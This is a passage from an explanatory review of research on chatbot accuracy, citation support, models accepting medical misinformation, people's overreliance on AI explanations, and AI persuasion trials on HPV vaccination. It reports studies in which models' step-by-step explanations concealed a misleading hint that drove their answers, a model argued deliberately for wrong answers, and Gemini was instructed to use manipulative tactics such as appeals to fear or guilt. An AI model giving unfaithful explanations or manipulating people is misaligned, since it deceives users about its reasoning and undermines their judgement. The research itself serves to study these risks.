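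*AI and Elections* (2026), by the nonprofit States United, gives the most encouraging figures. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, and in none of 402 answers the following January and February. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and Google had begun to answer many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, with no statements that could be wrong. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing, though it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

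Most questions about public policy have no official answer, unlike a voter registration deadline, which a secretary of state can confirm. For example, nobody can look up whether closing schools slowed a pandemic enough to justify the lost teaching. Graders can check the dates and figures in a chatbot's answer to such a question, but they also have to judge whether it describes the evidence fairly. Error rates for voting questions are therefore weak evidence of how well chatbots explain a contested policy.

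### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

Citations should help readers catch these errors, but only if the sources exist, support the claims in the answer, and are trustworthy.

Chatbots that write references from memory often get them wrong. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the scientific references requested in the BMJ Open audit scored an average of 40% for completeness, and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. In the rosacea comparison, which tested newer models, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoided fabrication but left readers with nothing to check.

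Chatbots that search the web usually link to real pages, so the more important problem is that those pages may not support their claims. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues measured this for medical answers with SourceCheckup, an automated test they described in Nature Communications in 2025. They split the answers of seven models into separate statements and compared each with its cited source. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. States United cites a study for The New York Times that found a similar problem in Google's AI summaries, 37% to 56% of which, depending on the model, made claims that their sources did not support.

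These percentages show how often a linked page doesn't support the statement it is cited for. They aren't error rates, because a model can state a fact correctly and link to the wrong page.

Few readers open the links, and citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted.

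The number and type of links in a chatbot's answer are poor guides to its accuracy. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between a chatbot's citation habits and how often it was right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited very different numbers and kinds of sources but were almost equally accurate. Muse Spark, the only chatbot that tended to cite social media, was wrong about as often when it did so as when it did not.

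### Who is behind the link

A source can be real and support the claim but still come from a business that profits from it. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Clinics in several countries sell these unproven treatments to patients and parents. According to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), 540 queries produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer. Of these links, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses that sell treatments, and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

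For-profit providers accounted for 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% of Gemini's and 24% of ChatGPT's, but only 8% of DeepSeek's, 4% of Claude's and 0.8% of Grok's. Such large differences suggest that developers can keep most of these businesses out of their answers. Grok's good result also shows that one measure is a poor guide to a chatbot's quality, because in the BMJ Open audit Grok gave more highly problematic answers than the researchers expected.

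About 17% of the for-profit links went to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, which nobody had asked about. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells simply to appear in related searches. A chatbot that searches the web has the same problem because it relies on the search results, and it also removes some of the signs that a source is selling something. Its answer presents the clinic's claim as a plain statement with a small link beside it, without the prices and booking form that a parent can see on the clinic's own website.

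The Simon Fraser researchers classified the links, so their results do not show how many answers were wrong. An answer could cite a clinic and still say the treatment is unproven. But stem cells were also one of the worst topics in the BMJ Open audit, and a large number of promotional pages would help explain why.

Answers to voting questions cite fewer commercial sources, but their links also don't always show whether a source is reliable. States United classified 3,481 links and found that 41.5% led to state and local government sites, 12.3% to Wikipedia and 7.6% to sites of mixed reliability such as Reddit and YouTube. A YouTube link in an answer looks the same whether it leads to an election office's official video or to one spreading rumours about the election.

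### How models judge what they read

A model that searches the web or reads a patient's records has to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2026) tested 20 models on this, using 140 health myths from Reddit, real hospital discharge notes in which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, and invented cases. The researchers asked each model to point out anything medically incorrect.

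In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models missed the false claim 8.9% of the time in the Reddit posts and 46.1% of the time in the discharge notes. One false claim in the notes was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, senior researcher Eyal Klang concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

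The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the two sets contained different claims. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum, while the discharge notes included advice such as avoiding citrus fruit before a blood test. A model may reject the garlic claim because its training data included text debunking it, or because the claim is absurd, and accept the citrus advice because it sounds harmless. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to write the same false claim both as a Reddit post and as a doctor's note.

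In a better test of wording within the study, Omar and colleagues presented the same claim with different justifications. The models were more likely overall to accept the claim when told, without evidence, that a senior clinician had confirmed it, though not when the claim came from Reddit. A warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences had a similar effect. Most other justifications made the models less likely to accept the claim or had no clear effect. When told that many people supported the claim, the models accepted it about an eighth of the time, down from nearly a third.

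*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) argues that clinical language also makes human readers less likely to question false claims, because they take the wording as a sign of credibility. That may be true, but Omar and colleagues tested only models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, already an old model, accepted 10.6%.

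Some models adapted for medicine were less sceptical than GPT-4o. For patients, this lack of scepticism matters most when they ask a chatbot to explain a hospital letter. If the letter contains a mistake, the chatbot may repeat it in clearer and friendlier language.

### When an official source changes

Advice to rely on official sources works best for rules that officials make. A state sets its own registration deadline, so the main risk is that the chatbot will give an old one. In the June voting test, DeepSeek based 20% of its English answers on past elections. Searching the web helps only if the model uses the one page with the new rule instead of the many that still describe the old one.

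Tests of accuracy can go out of date in the same way. Siebielec and Raciborski used questions and answers from the Polish website as they stood in May 2025, ten months before the chatbots answered them. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed a question about recent changes to Poland's vaccination schedule. They may have relied on old information, but if the schedule had changed again in those ten months, the answer key would have been out of date instead.

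Unlike a deadline, a health agency's statement about whether a vaccine is safe reports evidence and can be wrong. Until November 2025, the web page on vaccines and autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC then changed the page to say that this claim was not based on evidence. The following month, an expert committee of the World Health Organization reaffirmed that research shows no causal link. When Siebielec and Raciborski asked for good sources of vaccine information a few months later, ChatGPT and Copilot recommended both organisations.

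A chatbot that ranks sources by their official status has no good way to choose between the two. It could repeat whichever page its search returned first, or present the matter as an even dispute, the false balance that the BMJ Open raters looked for. A better answer would report that the CDC had changed its position and explain that large studies in several countries had found no link, but the model would have to weigh the studies themselves to write it. Researchers who take their answer key from a single agency have the same problem, because they could mark the same answer about vaccines and autism right in October 2025 and wrong in December.

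## Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

A wrong answer does little harm if the reader can see that it is wrong. A chatbot's tone and links don't reliably show which answers are wrong, so readers have to rely on what they already know and how accurate the chatbot has been before. To test how well readers do this, researchers must show them both right and wrong answers, because a study with only right answers can't distinguish careful readers from those who believe everything.

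### Rating medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by the HealthTap doctors. They divided 300 participants among three experiments. In the most relevant one, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

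| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Inaccurate AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants called inaccurate AI answers valid almost as often as accurate ones, and were about as willing to follow them. They rated the accurate AI answers significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The inaccurate ones also scored higher than the doctors' answers, but the difference could be due to chance. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), which covers the study's publication in NEJM AI, therefore overstates this result when it says that the preference for AI persisted even when the AI was wrong.

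The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison because they were brief forum replies, some hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's answers. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the participants imagined themselves as the patient instead of asking about their own health.

Some of the answers labeled "inaccurate" may have been doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer received that label if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians may also have rated the AI too harshly. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing their source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors' answers. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI lower. Readers may have failed to see a large difference between accurate and inaccurate answers partly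 because the difference was small.

In a much smaller study, physicians noticed differences that lay people missed. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT best for accuracy and completeness and least likely to cause harm, while the lay raters gave all three models similarly good marks. The lay raters tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate. The two groups had different rating questions, and only the physicians rated accuracy. The physicians found hardly any invented facts, so there were few obvious errors for the lay raters to miss.

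Readers who can't check an answer can still compare it with what they expected to hear. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In a scenario about a person with chest discomfort, some participants read the advice most people would expect, to go to the emergency room. Others read that the person should treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. A second scenario, on diet and cholesterol, also had an expected and an unexpected version. The researchers considered all the advice accurate.

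On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the expected advice 3.46 for credibility and the unexpected advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. Participants also rated the human nurse higher (3.53) than ChatGPT (3.21) and the AI nurse (3.13), but the advantage of expected advice was about the same for all three.

Judging advice by whether it sounds right works if the reader's expectations are correct. To a reader with a misconception, a chatbot that corrects it will seem less credible than it should, and one that repeats it may seem too credible. Some of the doubt about the reflux advice was reasonable, because an unnecessary trip to hospital is much less harmful than an untreated heart attack. The experiment included no false advice, so it does not show whether people would believe a familiar falsehood over a surprising truth.

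### When an explanation helps and when it misleads

An explanation ought to help readers catch mistakes because it gives them something to check. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole (nevus). An image-recognition program offered a diagnosis for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong.

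Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the program's confidence in it. Others also saw the areas of the photograph that had influenced the program, or similar photographs with the same diagnosis. A fourth group read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V explained the program's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

Participants were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with each kind of help. The last column is calculated from the other two.

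| Help | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Highlighted areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

Xu and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 points average to a gain of 7.7 points, which is the overall improvement they report for written explanations.

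The written explanation increased both the benefit of a right diagnosis and the harm of a wrong one. Whether people are better off with it therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The gains and losses cancel out when:

share of AI answers that are right = loss when wrong / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

If an AI that gives a written explanation is right less than about 61% of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)), people do better without it. Adding the explanation to a bare diagnosis raises people's accuracy by another 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by another 6.5 when the AI is wrong, so the addition helps only if the AI is right at least 58% of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, the bare diagnosis would lower people's accuracy by 3.0 points and the explained one by about 3.9.

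The break-even point is lower than the 69.7% that participants scored alone, so even an AI slightly less accurate than they were could have helped them. Perhaps they resisted some of its mistakes, or perhaps the photographs it got wrong were ones they would often have got wrong anyway. The break-even point applies only to this task and assumes that people would trust a less accurate AI just as much.

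Overall accuracy also counts all errors equally, although mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far worse than the reverse. With AI help, participants' accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. Since half of the photographs showed moles, the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the written explanations helped participants more than the highlighted areas or similar photographs did, and this advantage was greater among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. Vague or inaccurate wording apparently did little to deter participants. The misleading explanations more often applied a loose criterion to an ambiguous feature than described a feature that was not in the photograph, which was rare. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless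 mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A participant could see in the photograph that the mole was slightly lopsided and feel that they had checked the diagnosis.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine. They asked 320 people to predict a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course, and showed them GPT-4o's prediction. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made people follow wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. Their accuracy did not improve. People followed predictions no more often when the explanation was worded to be extremely persuasive than when it was neutral.

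An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked three models to explain their answers to medical exam questions step by step, then removed the detail behind each step from the question. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. When the researchers instead added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Someone who reads such an explanation sees a medical argument and cannot tell that the hint produced the answer.

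### How much expertise helps

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Working alone, the physicians gave the right diagnosis as their first choice only 11.5% of the time. With the AI's help, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed their accuracy, even with a written explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports Xu's view that an explanation's effect depends on how people use it. According to the study, lay people use it to form a belief, while experienced doctors test it against a diagnosis they already have in mind.

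But the physicians' baseline accuracy was only 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points. If a doctor switches from one wrong diagnosis to another because the AI suggested it, their score doesn't change, so the test wouldn't detect this form of overreliance.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more useful, though it has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, deference was 6.7 points more common among students than among physicians. However, a student who knew too little to identify any of the diseases without help would also count as deferential.

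The physicians were less independent if they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. When the AI's diagnosis came with a written explanation, the share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher in this order than when they made their own diagnosis first. Their final accuracy was about the same in either order, but by then they had all looked at each case twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without.

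Wrong suggestions can mislead doctors even in their own speciality. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions came without a written argument, so persuasive wording cannot explain why the radiologists followed them.

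*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a smaller study of X-ray interpretation, also found that wrong AI feedback did more harm to beginners. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both groups.

Some medical knowledge may not be enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training on 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third saw no explanations, a third saw correct ones and a third saw misleading ones. The misleading explanations were about as long as the correct ones and often drew false conclusions from accurate facts.

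EndoAI (2026) reports that misleading explanations significantly reduced students' accuracy, and that their confidence did not reliably show which of their answers were right. Correct explanations made no significant difference: students scored 21% without explanations and 23% with correct ones. Questions of this kind usually have four or five options, so the students were doing little better than guessing. That may be why they couldn't judge the explanations, but it is still odd that correct ones did not help.

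*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reported a much better result. Medical students who used a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than students without one, and more accurately than the model alone, so they must have got some cases right that the model got wrong. Unlike the students in the exam experiment, who saw deliberately misleading explanations, these students used a model that was meant to help them and made mistakes only by accident.

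The most encouraging evidence about explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

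Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. How often they followed its advice only partly supports this:

| Form of advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

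The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, following the advice meant choosing its first diagnosis. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those shown the list, but no more than those given little or no explanation. They did better than this last group mainly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% compared with 75%, but the radiologists' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

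Lay participants in Xu and colleagues' study also accepted more right diagnoses when they read an explanation, but they accepted more wrong ones too. The radiologists could compare each step of the explanation with the scan and with years of similar cases. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they also rejected some advice they should have taken.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

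People who know little about a subject might still learn from experience which assistant to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen.

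In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded participants in the fifth conversation, grouped by how accurate it had been in the first four.

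| Experiment | Feedback | Previously always right | Previously half right | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the second experiment, without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The percentages in the first two experiments are high partly because participants felt unsure about the last question, and about 40% would have changed their answer by chance.

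The third experiment tested the assistant's influence harder by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every assistant argued for a wrong answer, including those that had been right until then. About 3% of participants would have switched by chance. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure measures how often an assistant persuades people when its advice is correct.

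Participants had some ability to recognise bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who received no feedback accepted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones when the assistant disagreed with them. This difference disappeared when the assistant only stated its answer, so the discussion seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants did not become warier of an assistant after rejecting some of its arguments. In the last conversation of the second experiment, they followed the assistant that had always been wrong as often as the one that had always been right, although in a survey afterwards they rated the wrong one as having made more errors.

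Feedback worked mainly by reducing participants' initially high trust, but some trust remained. In the first experiment, 61% of participants still followed an assistant after seeing it fail four times. In the fourth, which used GPT-5, an assistant that had been right half the time was much less persuasive than one that had always been right.

The AI's truth advantage also depended on how confident people were in their own answers. Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements with the AI from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the AI's record could have affected the result. Among people who were 50% confident, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it was right. Most of this difference came from people whose original answers were right. The AI's estimated success rate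 with them fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence, while its rate with people whose original answers were wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

Models may also mislead people because they can defend a false claim better than most humans can. In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively.

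The first three experiments used psychology students, and the questions were puzzles with no consequences. In most of the conversations, the model had explicit permission to lie, so the results are better evidence of how well people detect falsehoods than of how often an ordinary chatbot will mislead them.

### Why feedback is rare

The participants who received feedback learned the right answer within minutes. People often wait weeks to find out whether health advice was good, and even then they may not be able to judge it from the outcome. Most colds clear up whether or not the recommended remedy works. Someone who skips a vaccine and stays healthy may not have been exposed to the virus, and someone who gets vaccinated never learns whether the vaccine prevented an illness. If a patient gets worse after following a chatbot's advice, the cause may be the advice, the disease or a missed tablet.

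Doctors get somewhat better feedback because they see many similar patients, receive test results and hear from colleagues when a diagnosis was wrong. Their judgement may therefore depend on years of correction as well as medical knowledge, and the experiments do not separate the two.

People may never find out whether a chatbot's answer about policy was right. When a government raises the minimum wage, no one can observe the same economy without the increase, and researchers may need years to produce a good estimate of the effect on jobs. Even then, a voter would have to remember what the chatbot had predicted. Jones and colleagues count political matters among those that are never decisively resolved. Voting rules are an exception, but a voter may learn that a deadline has passed only at the polling station, when it is too late to meet it.

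Even when people get feedback, it has limits. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was right, yet explanations still made them more likely to follow wrong predictions. GPT-4o was right in about 67% to 76% of the cases from which the researchers drew their questions. People who use such a model learn from experience that it is usually worth following, but not which of its next answers will be wrong. Ordinary chatbots are more like this model than like an assistant that is always wrong.

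### Accurate models and mistaken users

People can reach the wrong conclusion even when the model they use is accurate. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do, such as rest at home or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

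The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the ten scenarios directly. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Failure to recognise wrong answers was only part of the problem. A user may leave out an important symptom that the model was given when tested alone. The model may also mention the right condition among several others, and the user may choose the wrong one or forget it. Bean and colleagues attribute the gap to the interaction between people and models. They found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the gap.

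The result changes how to interpret the break-even calculation from the skin experiment, where every participant received a clear diagnosis and only had to decide whether to accept it. For a conversation, the calculation should use the share of right answers that users receive and understand, which may be much lower than the model's score on a test.

### From medical questions to policy

No experiment described here gave policy specialists and ordinary voters the same right and wrong chatbot answers. The puzzle and income-prediction experiments show that people have trouble judging AI advice outside medicine, but neither task involved political loyalties. A policy specialist might recognise that a chatbot has misrepresented the research on rent control, much as a radiologist recognises a diagnosis that doesn't fit the scan. Few people who ask about rent control have that knowledge, and specialists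 disagree about some policies.

In the puzzle experiments, confidence protected people from being misled mainly when their own answers were right. People who were confidently wrong were still fairly easy to correct, but they had no political reason to defend their answers. A voter may be sure of a false statistic about immigration or crime because their party repeats it, and would probably be harder to correct.

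Landrum and colleagues included one scenario that involved personal values, in which a woman asked whether to freeze her eggs. The advice was neutral, conservative-leaning (stressing starting a family and conceiving naturally) or liberal-leaning (stressing personal choice). Participants rated the neutral advice 3.42 for credibility, the liberal-leaning advice 3.34 and the conservative-leaning advice 3.06. How they voted made no significant difference, so there was no sign that they found the version closest to their own politics more credible. But the typical participant saw no political bias in any version, and a more openly partisan answer might have divided them. The versions also differed in the values they expressed, so the ratings do not show whether people can recognise a false claim about policy.

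Public debate partly makes up for what individual voters do not know. If a candidate invents a figure about hospital waiting times, opponents and journalists have a reason to check it, and voters may hear the correction. When a chatbot gives the same figure in a private conversation, only the voter sees it, and a voter who finds the answer convincing has little reason to check it.

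## Effects on public beliefs, knowledge and behaviour

What people believe weeks after a conversation, and whether they act on it, matters more for public health and public opinion than what they believe minutes later. In the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month, and the falls in conspiracy belief that Costello, Pennycook and Rand recorded lasted at least two months. Vaccination is harder to influence, because a parent who changes their mind still has to book an appointment.

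### Chatbots and the HPV vaccine

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada. Each had a child who was eligible for the HPV vaccine but had not received it or might not have. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine, which was about 600 words long. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for hesitating. It wrote to one of these groups in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and to the other in a conversational tone, with no more than three sentences per message.

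Parents rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year, from 0 to 100. The average at the start was 27. The researchers report the effects as Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two groups with how much individuals vary:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If it is 25 points, a difference of 12.5 points gives a d of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Researchers can use d to compare results on different scales, but it does not measure how many people changed their behaviour.

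Immediately afterwards, parents in all three groups that received a message had higher intentions to vaccinate than those who received none. The effect was d = 0.53 for the government material, 0.48 for the chatbot in its usual style and 0.33 for the conversational one. Changes in parents' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, so these effects are very roughly 13, 12 and 8 points. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, and the effect of the government material had shrunk to d = 0.17. None of the three led more parents to report that their child had received the vaccine.

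Parents in the fourth group, who read an existing text, responded at least as well as those who talked to a chatbot. Without that group, the trial would have looked like a success, because a short chatbot conversation raised intentions by about 12 points. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*. That comparison is relevant to parents who would otherwise have read nothing, but a health service deciding whether to pay for a chatbot needs to know whether it works better than the existing text.

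The follow-up results are less certain than the immediate ones. According to the preprint *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), about 19% of parents in the chatbot groups gave no rating after the conversation, compared with 10% to 13% in the other two groups. By day 45, only 893 parents were still answering. The government material had a significant effect then and the chatbots did not, but this alone does not prove that the material worked better. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about vaccination. Only 82 parents reported by day 45 that their child had had the vaccine, so the trial had roughly an even chance of missing a five-percentage-point rise in vaccination.

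A larger trial by Costello's group, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, also compared a chatbot with existing material. In October 2025, it recruited 7,368 Americans who had an unvaccinated child of eligible age or did not yet have children. Some talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them to vaccinate; others read a CDC brochure or talked with the model about an unrelated subject. The table shows the immediate effects on intentions in both trials, relative to participants who received no persuasive message.

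| Trial and measure | Chatbot | Official material |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and Canada: usual style (d) | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| US, UK and Canada: conversational style (d) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| US only: intention to vaccinate sons (points) | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| US only: intention to vaccinate daughters (points) | 7.7 | 5.5 |

In the US trial, the chatbot's lead of about two points over the brochure could be due to chance. An unplanned analysis found that the chatbot was more likely than the brochure to raise a parent's intentions by over 30 points. If that result holds up, a chatbot conversation may persuade a minority of parents more than a brochure would, perhaps those with a specific worry that the brochure does not address.

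The researchers also had a second AI model with web search check all 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made, and it rated only 0.4% medically inaccurate. An almost entirely accurate chatbot was about as persuasive as an official brochure. The chatbot evidently did not need errors to persuade people here, but the trial cannot show that its accuracy convinced them, because it did not test an inaccurate chatbot.

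Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier US trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a CDC brochure. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot, so the extra time may explain the difference.

The most encouraging result on behaviour comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province, China. Parents of girls in half of the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the others received only the usual local vaccination campaign. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of 1,294 parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of 1,377 in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked. By the end of the two weeks, 1.3% of the girls in the chatbot group and 0.1% in the other had been vaccinated.

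The chatbot did not make parents significantly more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. But 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the other group. Since about three-quarters of the parents were willing from the start, the chatbot may have worked mainly by helping them act. Many asked about the right age, the price, where to find the vaccine and how to book it.

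The trial in the US, the UK and Canada found the opposite of the Chinese trial, with higher intentions but no detectable change in behaviour. Its parents were far more reluctant, and they had only a single conversation, with no continuing help with appointments. But the Chinese trial did not compare the chatbot with a good leaflet or a booking guide, so it does not show that parents needed a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues cite a similar pattern in bowel cancer screening, where a chatbot made people more willing to provide a stool sample but not to have a colonoscopy, which takes much more effort.

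### Policies and invented supplements

In a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would act. They compared one-sided information cards with conversations with Gemini 3 Pro. They instructed the model either to promote a position using specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or only to promote the position without deceiving anyone.

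In the health part of the study, participants chose a problem with sleep, digestion or inflammation and read about two fictional supplements for it. One typically worked better but carried a higher risk of side effects. After the conversation or the cards, participants could give up part of a cash bonus for a trial supply of the supplement they preferred, or ask to consult a health adviser about it.

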